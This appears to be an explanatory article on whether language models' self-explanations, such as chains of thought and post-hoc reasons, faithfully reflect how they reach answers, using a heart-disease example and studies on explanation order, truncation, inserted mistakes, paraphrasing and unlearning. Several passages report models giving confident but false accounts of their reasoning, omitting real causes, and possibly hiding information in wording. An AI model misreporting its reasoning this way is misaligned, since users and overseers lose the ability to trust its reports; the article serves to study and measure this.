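# Explanations Written by Language Models: How They Are Produced, Tested and Used to Understand AI Decisions

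## What model-written explanations are and what they are meant to do

A model-written explanation is a text in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer. The model may write out its reasoning before answering or justify the answer afterward. Researchers call both kinds self-explanations, and people read them to learn why the model answered as it did. Readers most need to know whether they can trust these explanations in fields like medicine and law, where people act on the answers.

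### One process for answers and explanations

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step, the model's neural network takes in all the text so far and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the network picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes experiments on the internals of the company's model Claude, reports that the model performs billions of computations for each word it writes.

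The reader sees the model's words but not the computations that produced them. When a user asks why the model gave an answer, the question becomes part of the text, and the same network continues that text token by token. It has no written record of its earlier computations to copy from. The explanation may still carry information about the answer, since the same network produced both and its internal states from earlier tokens feed into later ones. But this procedure only produces a likely continuation, and an invented reason can be as likely as the true one.

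Training may make models more likely to give reasons that sound right. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, point out that models learn from trillions of tokens of human writing and so learn to produce the explanations people would write. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model using people's ratings of its answers, and raters reward answers that read as coherent. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this works against accurate explanations, but their argument rests on how training works, and they do not measure the effect.

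### Two patients and four kinds of text

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two patients whom a language model assesses for heart disease. Their profiles differ only in age, but the model gives different answers. Suppose both are men with the findings in one of the study's sample descriptions: chest pain that is not typical of angina, no angina during exercise, a flat ST segment (one stretch of the heart trace), and normal fasting blood sugar, resting ECG, cholesterol and blood pressure. The model answers that the man between 40 and 50 does not have heart disease and that the man between 60 and 70 does. A doctor who has only the younger man's result would want to know the reason for it.

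She might read a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. It could cover the chest pain, the ECG and the cholesterol before concluding "no". The model generates each new token based on the text before it, so this reasoning can influence the answer, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering, and the full chain of thought of such a model is called a reasoning trace. In a trace the model may restate the problem, try an approach, check an intermediate result and drop a path that fails. The doctor will probably never see the trace. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can request a reasoning summary, which is a shortened version of the trace written by a different model. Claude 5 and later models return no reasoning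 text by default. For the models OpenAI hosts, its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that users get the reasoning only in summarised form. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, are an exception, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to pass on the full text.

A reasoning summary can therefore be wrong because the trace misrepresents how the model reached its answer, or because the summary misrepresents the trace. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but this claim is only about whether the summary matches the trace.

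The doctor could also ask "why?" after the model has answered. The reply is a post-hoc explanation. The answer is already part of the text that the model continues, so the model can write reasons to fit it.

Feature attribution, an older family of methods, usually produces a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), one for each token of the input, where aᵢ estimates how much token i mattered to the answer (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). One way to obtain aᵢ is to delete or mask the token and measure how much the model's output changes. For the younger man, the list might give "between 40 and 50" a high score and "normal cholesterol" a low one. Prose can express things that separate scores cannot, for instance that a flat ST segment counts for little in a man under 50. But scores are easier to test, because each one corresponds to a piece of the input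 that an experimenter can remove to see whether the answer changes, while a sentence of free text often matches no such piece.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much of the later literature takes its two central terms from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on how to evaluate explanations. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have one without the other.

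A model's explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer, as an example from simple addition shows. Researchers at Anthropic traced what happens inside Claude when it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit exactly, which together yield 95. Yet when a user asks how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. Their method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation, so it provides stronger evidence that the two paths exist than that no carrying happens anywhere in the model.

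Agarwal and colleagues imagine a student who asks a model what 5! equals. If the model has memorised the answer, a faithful explanation would be that it recalled the answer, which would teach the student nothing. The student needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, whether or not the model multiplied anything, so an unfaithful explanation can be better for teaching. Unfaithful explanations can do great harm in court, however. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

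A trace can also be faithful to what the model relied on and still be incorrect, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes. If the model gave the younger man's age far more weight than a cardiologist would, a faithful explanation would show that, and the doctor could discount the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot rate an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. Readers need the explanation because they don't know how the model reached its answer, so they can only report how convincing it sounds. A test of faithfulness therefore needs an observable proxy for the model's hidden process.

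### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests rested on three assumptions, which researchers had mostly left unstated.

The *model assumption* holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that behave identically. An explanation is also unfaithful if it leads to decisions other than the model's own, which experimenters can check by having a person read the explanation and predict the model's answer. The addition example shows a weakness in this assumption, because carrying the 1 and combining two parallel paths are different processes that give the same sum whenever the model adds correctly. Under the assumption, they count as one process, so a test that compares only answers would never catch Claude's false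 account of its arithmetic.

Under the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Similar cases should therefore get similar explanations when the answers are similar, and different explanations when the answers differ. The two patients' records are nearly identical but their answers are opposite, so if the model gives the same reasons for both men, at least one explanation has left something out. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this assumption is more useful for refuting an explanation method than for confirming it, since confirmation would take a very large number of inputs. The assumption also doesn't define "similar". For example, a twenty-year difference in age changes only a few characters of the text, but a cardiologist would consider it a large change.

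The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Feature attribution often relies on it, as do erasure tests, in which the experimenter deletes the highest-scoring words and expects the answer to change, or deletes the lowest-scoring words and expects it to stay the same. The assumption might not hold for the patients, because age might matter only in combination with the flat ST segment. Jacovi and Goldberg consider criticism of the assumption justified and do not commit themselves to the assumption. Mayne and colleagues similarly object that tests that vary one concept at a time can miss how a model combines several.

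Researchers had mostly used these assumptions to look for counterexamples, which Jacovi and Goldberg thought unproductive. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it loses information, and there will always be some input for which it is wrong. They proposed instead measuring degrees of faithfulness for a particular model and task, or for a neighbourhood of similar inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on machine-written descriptions of what happens inside a model, adopts the same graded view. One bad explanation is therefore weak evidence about a method as a whole, though it may matter a great deal to the patient concerned.

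### Three questions a reader may be asking

The doctor may want to know whether the explanation reflects what produced the model's answer about the younger man. She may want to predict what the model would answer for her next patient. Or she may only want to judge whether this answer is right. People who ask for an explanation tend to want all three at once, but an explanation can serve one purpose well and another badly.

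Some researchers use prediction as a test of faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues assume that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies a similar standard, that the explanation should tell a reader what would change the behaviour. I accept this as a minimum, but prediction and faithfulness are only loosely linked.

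Claude's account of carrying the 1 is false, even though it lets a reader predict Claude's sums perfectly. A reader may also predict correctly without the explanation, as a doctor might guess the older man's result from knowing that heart disease becomes more common with age. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that an experimenter can hardly ensure that people predict from the explanation and not from what they already know about the world.

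How plausible an explanation sounds is a poor guide to how well it helps people predict a model's other answers. In the experiments of *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), people read a model's explanation of one answer and then guessed how the model would answer altered versions of the input. The accuracy of their guesses did not correlate with how plausible the explanations were.

Explanations can also help users judge the model's answer. The aim is then appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical system to show that an explanation can serve this aim and still be entirely unfaithful. The system highlights words that supposedly drove its decision, but it picks random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing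 than highlighted commas, so they trust the system more when it is right and perform better. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides, so better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### What a faithful explanation would have to say

Suppose the model's explanation for the younger man's result is that heart disease is unlikely because his chest pain is not typical of angina, his ECG and cholesterol are normal, and exercise does not bring on angina. Every item matches his record, and the reasoning sounds medically sensible. But every item is also true of the older man, for whom the model gave the opposite answer. A doctor who relied on this explanation would wrongly expect the model to answer "no" for him too.

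A faithful explanation would have to say that being under 50 favoured a "no", and that the answer could have been "yes" for an older man with the same findings. A fuller one would say roughly at what age the answer changes and whether that age depends on the flat ST segment. Models have done badly when asked for this kind of detail. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the smallest change to an input that would reverse their own prediction. The models found it about 15% of the time, averaged across models and three datasets, one of them on heart disease.

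The difference between the model's answers for the two men could be chance if its answers vary from one run to the next, so an experimenter would first have to give the model each case several times. Even a stable difference shows only that age can change the answer when everything else stays the same. The normal ECG may have influenced the answer more, and an explanation that correctly mentions age may still be wrong about the ECG. To check this, the doctor would need further pairs of patients who differ in other findings.

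## Explanations written before the answer and after it

The doctor can ask the model to give its reasons before its answer or after it. The two replies may look much the same, but most language models generate text from left to right, so the order determines which part could have affected the other.

### Two orders, two formulas

Let x be the input (the patient's record and the doctor's instructions), y the answer and e the explanation. The vertical bar means "given". A model that explains first produces a particular explanation and answer with probability

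p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

It writes the explanation from the record and instructions alone. Then it chooses the answer from a text that also contains the explanation. For a model that answers first, the probability is

p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

Here the model chooses the answer from the record and instructions, and then writes an explanation to follow that answer.

Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, derive both formulas from the probability of the pair, p(y, e | x). The two products are equal by the rules of probability. But a language model run in both orders may give products that differ, because "yes" straight after a record and "yes" after a record and a paragraph of reasons continue two different texts, and ordinary training doesn't force the two sets of probabilities to be consistent.

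To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model explains the older man's case before answering, and writes one of two explanations. With probability 0.7 it lists his normal findings, and then answers "yes, heart disease" with probability 0.2. With probability 0.3 it discusses his age and the flat ST segment, and then answers "yes" with probability 0.9. The total probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. If asked for the answer first, the same model might give "yes" a probability of 0.6. The doctor who wanted reasons first would then probably read "no", while a colleague who wanted the answer first would probably read "yes". The explanation the colleague read next would almost certainly mention age and the ST segment, because those findings fit a "yes", whether or not they led the model to it.

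### What each order guarantees

An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, but it may still describe the cause correctly. If the model answered "no" because of the younger man's age and then writes that he is under 50, the explanation is right about that. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. Causal faithfulness means that the answer depends on the written reasoning, which is possible only if the reasoning comes first. Explanatory faithfulness is faithfulness in the usual sense and is possible in either order.

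An explanation written before the answer can strongly influence it. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, tested a driving model that looks at a camera image, writes its reasoning and then chooses a direction. They replaced the reasoning with a fixed text that did not match the scene and left the image unchanged. The model's F1 score, which combines how often its choices are right with how many of the true cases it finds, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. When they instead kept the model's own description of the scene and randomly reversed the direction words, the score was 16.80%. The model mostly followed the conclusion in the text, even though it still had the image.

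The same swaps had little effect on a second task, in which the model plots a path to a target. The average error rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the mismatched text and to 1.88 with the reversed directions. So reasoning written before the answer may control one kind of decision and barely affect another. It may also have no effect because the answer is already fixed inside the model. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that models can have such pre-committed answers before they write their chain of thought.

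These guarantees apply to the order in which the model generates text, which may differ from the order the reader sees. A model that writes a hidden reasoning trace has reasoned before its visible reply begins. If the doctor tells it to answer first, she sets only the order of the visible reply.

Masked diffusion models, a newer type of language model, don't have to write a reply from left to right. They start with a blank reply and fill it in over many steps, usually beginning with the tokens they predict with the most confidence. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked one such model, LLaDA, to print its answer above its reasoning. LLaDA settled the answer to simple additions after about 10 of 256 steps. Sums with brackets took about 63 steps, and by then many of the reasoning tokens below the answer had also settled. When the researchers forced LLaDA to fill in the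 reply from left to right, it settled the bracketed sums after about 12 steps. With this kind of model, an explanation that appears below the answer may therefore have helped to produce it.

### The e-SNLI experiments

The comparison between explaining before the answer and explaining after it goes back to *e-SNLI*, by Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018). They took a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs and paid people to explain each pair's label. The label states whether the first sentence implies the second ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In one pair, the first sentence describes a man leaning over a pickup truck and the second says he is touching a truck. The label is entailment, and the annotator explained that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

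The researchers then trained small neural networks, much simpler than today's language models, to produce labels and explanations. In the answer-first design, a classifier picked the label and another part of the network wrote an explanation that began from that label. In the explain-first design, one network wrote an explanation from the sentence pair and a second network predicted the label from the explanation alone. They built two versions of the explain-first design, one with attention, which lets a network draw on individual words of the input as it writes.

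| Design | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation first | 81.59% | 49.80% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The last column is based on the first 100 test examples, which were graded by hand. It counts only examples with a correct label, and the answer-first design had 80 of these. Camburu and colleagues concluded that explaining first lowers accuracy slightly but gives more grounds to trust that the model chose a correct label for the right reasons.

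The designs differed in more than order. The researchers chose settings for the answer-first network that gave the best label accuracy, and settings for the explain-first networks that best predicted human explanations. The explain-first networks also trained only on explanations, while the answer-first network had to learn both to predict labels and to explain them. Attention alone added about 14 percentage points between the two explain-first versions, nearly as much as the 15-point gap between the answer-first design and the explain-first design without attention.

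A correct explanation in this experiment is only a good argument for the right label. In her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) warns against confusing this with a faithful explanation. She adds that in the answer-first design, the part that writes the explanation has no access to the classifier's inner workings. It could write a strong argument for a label the classifier reached through a crude shortcut. Such shortcuts exist in this dataset. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair still got 66 of the 100 labels right, though under 7% of the explanations from a similar network were correct.

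### Pipelines and joint models

The explain-first design in e-SNLI is stricter than an ordinary chain of thought. Its formula is

p(e | x) · p(y | e)

The second factor no longer contains x, so the answer can depend on x only through the text. Suppose a hospital built its heart disease model this way. If the explanations for both men listed only the findings they share, the second network would receive the same text both times and have no basis for giving different answers. To tell the men apart, it would need explanations that differed, for example by mentioning age. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model can still take the age directly from the record, even if the text leaves it out.

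The strict pipeline has its own weaknesses. The first network could write "this record looks like heart disease" and the second could copy that answer, leaving it unclear why the first network wrote it. The wording of an explanation can also reveal the label. When Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict labels from the human explanations alone, it was right 96.83% of the time. Part of that accuracy may come from phrasing, since the annotators had favoured certain templates for certain labels, such as "just because … doesn't mean …" for neutral pairs. The researchers had the 11% of explanations closest to such templates rewritten, but subtler patterns of phrasing could remain.

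The explanation can also contain too little information. "A woman is a person" explains why "a woman is in the park" implies "a person is in the park", but it also explains why the same statement contradicts "nobody is in the park". A network can't predict the label from that explanation alone.

A joint model is a single network trained to produce both the answer and the explanation, as most current chat models do. It still generates one token at a time, so one of the two comes first. Jang and Lukasiewicz compared a joint model with explain-first and predict-first systems, all built on the language model T5-base. The explain-first and predict-first systems each used one network to predict and another to explain. The predictor in their explain-first system received both the input and the explanation, unlike the one in e-SNLI.

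On the e-SNLI data, the three were close, with 90.91% accuracy for the joint model, 90.81% for predict-first and 89.22% for explain-first. The gaps were larger on the five-choice version of CosE, a set of common-sense questions, where the scores were 53.43%, 57.74% and 46.93% in the same order. Much of the explain-first system's deficit arose because its predictor had been trained on human explanations and was then given worse, machine-written ones. After training on machine-written explanations, it reached 90.34% on e-SNLI and 55.94% on CosE. A comparison of orders can therefore end up measuring a mismatch between training and use.

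Jang and Lukasiewicz also tested how often another network could recover the correct answer from each system's explanations alone. On the same CosE questions, it did so 57.99% of the time with predict-first explanations and 36.15% with explain-first ones. They hold that a faithful explanation must have this link to the label. But the link is weak evidence of faithfulness here, because the predict-first explainer receives an answer and writes to fit it, and it is a separate network from the one that predicted the answer.

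### Experiments that change only the order

Prompting allows a cleaner comparison, since an experimenter can keep the model fixed and reverse the order of the answer and explanation in the instructions. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) did this with two models that take images and text, Qwen-VL and LLaVA, each with about 7 billion parameters. The instructions were otherwise the same, and the models returned an answer and a short explanation in one structured reply. One dataset, A-OKVQA, has questions about pictures that require outside knowledge. In another, e-SNLI-VE, the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives accuracy on A-OKVQA and F1 on e-SNLI-VE, in percent, before any fine-tuning.

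| Test | Qwen-VL, explanation first | Qwen-VL, answer first | LLaVA, explanation first | LLaVA, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, easy | 86.2 | 87.8 | 76.7 | 76.0 |
| A-OKVQA, hard | 80.0 | 75.7 | 65.7 | 75.7 |
| e-SNLI-VE, entailment | 81.3 | 81.7 | 63.3 | 67.2 |
| e-SNLI-VE, neutral | 55.1 | 54.1 | 14.2 | 11.4 |
| e-SNLI-VE, contradiction | 79.2 | 52.1 | 62.4 | 75.6 |

Most differences are small. A-OKVQA has only 70 hard questions, so Qwen-VL's lead there amounts to three questions. The differences are larger on the 5,720 contradiction pairs, where explaining first raised Qwen-VL's score by 27 points and lowered LLaVA's by 13. Qwen-VL gave the same answer in both orders on only 58.1% of those pairs.

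Formatting may explain some of this. When the models explained first, they gave more replies that the scoring software could not read, such as ones that rejected all the options. Fine-tuning on examples in both orders removed most of these errors, and Qwen-VL then scored 87.4% and 88.4% on contradictions in the two orders, with 93.5% agreement between them. The fine-tuning also taught the models the task, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better formatting.

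In the third dataset, Winoground, the model reads a caption and picks the matching image from two. Answering before explaining mainly made Qwen-VL more likely to pick the second image, with little change in its average accuracy. When the first image was correct, the model was right 71.5% of the time if it explained first and 42.5% if it answered first. When the second was correct, the figures were 55.5% and 82.5%. Average accuracy was 63.5% when it explained first and 62.5% when it answered first.

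Comparing a model's answers when it explains first and when it explains afterward is a weak test of faithfulness. Liang and colleagues propose this test, arguing that if an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning, moving it should barely change the answer. But a changed answer suggests that the explanation helped cause the answer when it came first, and leaves open whether the explanation that came second was accurate. Matching answers are also weak evidence of faithfulness. LLaVA got 0.8% right on the Winoground task where the second image was correct, yet its answers agreed 98.7% of the time because it picked the first image almost every time in both orders.

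In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) tested both orders on text, using GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which are now several generations old. The models labelled documents from five datasets and quoted the passages that supported each label. Order had no significant effect on Gemini's results. GPT-4 did better on four of the five datasets when it labelled first, scoring 87.0% against 83.3% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Three of GPT-4's differences were significant. Elbakian and Carton conclude that order does not matter, which fits Gemini's results better than GPT-4's. The explanations they tested were only quotations, which leave a model little room to work anything out.

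Lin and colleagues also found that models scored higher when they answered first. They trained one driving model on an even mix of both orders, so that they could switch the order without changing the model. It scored 74.04% when it chose the direction first and 71.71% when it reasoned first. Two general models, tested on three sets of questions about videos, scored 1 to 4 points higher when they answered first in all six comparisons.

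Arithmetic gives the opposite result. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, lost up to 67% of its accuracy when it had to give the answer before the reasoning. Maths word problems take several steps, and writing them out lets the model build on intermediate results. Recognising a turn in the road or a personal attack in a comment needs fewer such results, and a poor explanation can then mislead the model. Readers therefore have more reason to think that written reasoning contributed to the answer in a long calculation than in a quick classification. The heart disease case could be either kind, and the doctor can't tell which from the reply.

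### What the model can draw on when asked "why?"

Suppose the model has answered "no" for the younger man and the doctor asks why. The model can draw only on the conversation and the internal states the network computes from it. These include the states that led to "no", so the explanation could in principle reveal, for instance, that the model nearly answered "yes".

The internal states depend only on the text and the network, so if the doctor pasted the same conversation into a fresh session with the same model, the network would compute essentially the same states. The only record of the software's random draw is the token it picked. If the model gave "no" a probability of 0.55 and the draw came out "no", chance is the only true reason the answer wasn't "yes", and a confident list of medical reasons would hide that.

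*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) demonstrates this with a guessing game in which a model was shown ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly. No secret choice existed, because every run reached that point with the same text and so the same internal state. When the text instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When the model picked an option at random and the researchers added it to the conversation, its later preferences followed that option in about 99% of cases, and so did its explanations. The model could also recover a reason if the researchers had supplied both the choice and the reason beforehand. When the text contained no reason, the model produced one to fit the choice.

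An arbitrary pick is an extreme case. The heart disease answer depends on the record, so a later explanation of it can be accurate. But a model can leave a reason out of its reply even when that reason is written in the text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasons into models' reasoning traces that led them to omit an expected item, such as Einstein, from their answers. A follow-up reply counted as disclosure only if the model named the inserted reason and said it caused the omission. Other replies gave a different, false reason or were too vague to give one.

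Different wordings of the doctor's question, such as "Why did you say no?" and "He turned out to have heart disease, so why did you say no?", may also produce different accounts of the same answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge the ages of authors, then told them the truth and asked for an explanation. Only 4 of 603 explanations blamed the text or the set-up for the error. The model that described its bias most fluently also showed that bias most strongly. The study treats such explanations as plausible writing, not as a record of how the models reached their answers. However, the models gave all of these explanations after learning the truth, and might have explained themselves differently without it. Finding out whether models know anything about themselves that an outsider does not requires a different test, in which someone predicts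 their other answers.

### How asking for an explanation can change the answer

Asking for the explanation first can change the answer, because the answer then follows extra text. Models also tend to be more confident in answers that follow an explanation, as Siegel and colleagues observed when they ran models in both orders. After a model writes three sentences in favour of "no", its context contains more text supporting "no" than the record alone provided.

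Asking for an explanation can change the answer even when the answer comes first, because the request is part of the prompt x from which the model computes p(y | x). In Elbakian and Carton's experiments, GPT-4 labelled health claims from the HealthFC dataset correctly 73.3% of the time when it gave only a label, and 83.5% when it gave a label followed by supporting quotations. The quotations could not have improved the label because they came after it, but the prompt was also different. It probably differed by more than the instruction, since its worked examples would also have shown human-selected evidence.

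The ten-point gain probably overstates the effect. The researchers sampled 300 documents per dataset, but their published explain-first counts for HealthFC cover only the 254 for which GPT-4 returned a valid quotation. The answer-first score of 83.5% probably leaves out documents too, because no whole number of documents out of 300 gives that percentage. If GPT-4 did worse on the omitted documents, leaving them out would raise the score. On WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments, GPT-4 always returned a valid quotation in the explain-first condition, and the request raised accuracy only from 77.7% to 79.0%, or about four comments in 300.

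Training a model on explanations can also change its answers. Lin and colleagues' driving model scored 73.49% when trained to give only directions, and 74.50% when trained to give a direction and then explain it. Because the model gives the direction before the explanation, the researchers attribute the gain to what it learned from explanations during training.

For the doctor, this means that an explanation applies only to the prompt that produced it. If the hospital's system normally returns only "yes" or "no" and she runs the younger man's record again, asking for reasons before the answer, she may get a different answer. Even if the answer is the same, the new reasoning played no part in the original one. Asking "why?" in the original conversation keeps the answer she wants explained, but the model then writes its explanation to support an answer it has already given.

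## Testing whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

If the doctor asks for reasons first, the model writes a chain of thought that could influence its answer. An experimenter can check whether it does by changing the chain but not the question and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed four such changes in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and many later tests adapt them. In the 2023 experiments, a chat model with 175 billion parameters answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing a chain of usually three to six sentences before choosing each option.

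### Four ways to change a chain

The simplest change is to cut the chain short. The researchers had the model answer with none of the chain's sentences, then with only the first, then with the first two, and so on. If the answer no longer changes after the first sentence, the model probably wrote the rest with its conclusion already fixed.

They also had a second model rewrite one sentence of the chain so that it contained an error, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four televisions. In the original chain, the model multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

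A chain of reasoning may also help a model regardless of its content, because every extra token gives the network another round of computation before it answers. The model might use those rounds for work that doesn't appear in the text. To test this, the researchers replaced the chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain. The dots never raised accuracy and slightly lowered it on two sets of questions. Extra length alone therefore didn't help this model, but the model could still have done unstated work while writing real sentences.

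Researchers now also use the same replacement to measure whether the answer depends on the chain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version that replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and scores the chain 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Cutting the chain to zero sentences measures much the same thing.

Finally, a model could hide information in its choice of words or punctuation, where a human reader would miss it. Lanham and colleagues had a model that couldn't see the question reword the opening sentences of each chain of thought, then had the original model continue from there. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the exact wording probably hid nothing important. They reworded only the opening because the last sentences usually state the answer, which a paraphrase would have kept.

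### The area over the curve

The researchers summarised the cutting test in one number, the area over the curve (AOC). The curve plots m(k) against k/n, where m(k) is the share of cases in which the model gives its original answer after reading only the first k of n sentences. The AOC is 1 minus the area under this curve.

Suppose the heart disease model writes four-sentence chains. With 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 sentences left, it gives its original answer in 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of cases. If straight lines join these points, the area under the curve is (0.65 + 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.80, so the AOC is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. If the model always gave its original answer, even with no chain, the AOC would be 0.

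Chains differ in length, so the researchers weighted the AOC for each length by how common that length was. If 60% of the chains had four sentences and an AOC of 0.20, and 40% had five sentences and an AOC of 0.30, the overall AOC would be 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.24. The mistake test uses the same measure.

| Questions | AOC, cutting | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
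|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
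| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC, the measure of how much answers depend on the chain, even though the chain raised accuracy by only about a point. A chain can make right answers wrong as well as wrong answers right, so accuracy alone isn't a good measure of how much the model relied on it.

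On all eight sets, adding mistakes to the reasoning affected the answers more than cutting it short. After a cut, the model can still answer from the question, whereas a mistake gives it text that points to a different answer. Chance may also contribute, because the model wrote a new ending to its reasoning after each mistake, which could sometimes change the answer even without an error.

Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. In a separate experiment with addition problems, dependence fell as models grew and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models give less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. But the experiments showed that larger models have less need to write out their reasoning, and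 a model that doesn't need to write its steps may still describe them correctly.

### Answers that survive the test

A model may have used its chain even if it gives the same answer when the chain is removed. Suppose the model writes that the older man is over 60 and has a flat ST segment, and then answers "yes". It may base that answer on those two statements, but work out the same answer directly from the record if the experimenter deletes them. The removal test would then wrongly suggest that the model had not used the chain.

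Ignoring an inserted mistake may also be good behaviour. If the false sentence says the younger man has high cholesterol, the doctor would want the model to check the record and disregard the sentence. The mistake test treats the unchanged answer as evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the chain. But the model may even correct the error in the sentences it writes next, which would mean it was using the chain closely.

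Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to learn how the model really reached its answers. They present each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, and they don't know how much weight to give each one.

### Unlearning a single step

Deleting a sentence from a chain may leave the same information in the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, and the model can rebuild the sentence from them. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the parameters themselves.

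In one study, researchers had a model answer a question with a written chain of reasoning, which they split into sentences. For each sentence, they trained a copy of the model to give that sentence a lower probability, adjusting only a part of the network that earlier research had linked to stored facts. Then they had the copy answer the question without writing out any reasoning. If the answer changed, they concluded that the sentence had described something the model relied on.

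They score this in two ways. The hard score is 1 for a chain if unlearning at least one of its sentences changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. The soft score applies to a single sentence i:

soft score = p(y | M) − p(y | Mᵢ)

Here y is the original answer, M is the original model, and Mᵢ is the copy that has unlearned sentence i. If the probability of "no" for the younger man fell from 0.80 to 0.35 after the model unlearned a sentence about his age, that sentence would score 0.45.

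Across four small models and four sets of questions, unlearning a sentence changed the answer for 22% to 71% of chains. Inserting mistakes in the same chains changed the answer for 16% to 65%. Unlearning changed the answer more often in 12 of the 16 comparisons.

The researchers used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain, so a removal test would score every chain as unfaithful. But the unlearning results suggest that many of the chains stated information the model used when it answered directly. In Siegel and colleagues' terms, such a chain can have explanatory faithfulness without causal faithfulness, because it describes the basis of an answer that the model could have given without it.

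Unlearning a sentence could also change the answer by damaging the model. To check, Tutek and colleagues gave each copy 20 other questions from the same set, and on average the copies kept about 95% or more of their original answers. Scores on a general exam also barely changed. But damage limited to the subject of the unlearned sentence could go undetected with only 20 questions. Another problem is that some sentences simply state the answer. Unlearning such a sentence lowered the answer's probability in one chain the researchers analysed, but that is little evidence of the model's reasons.

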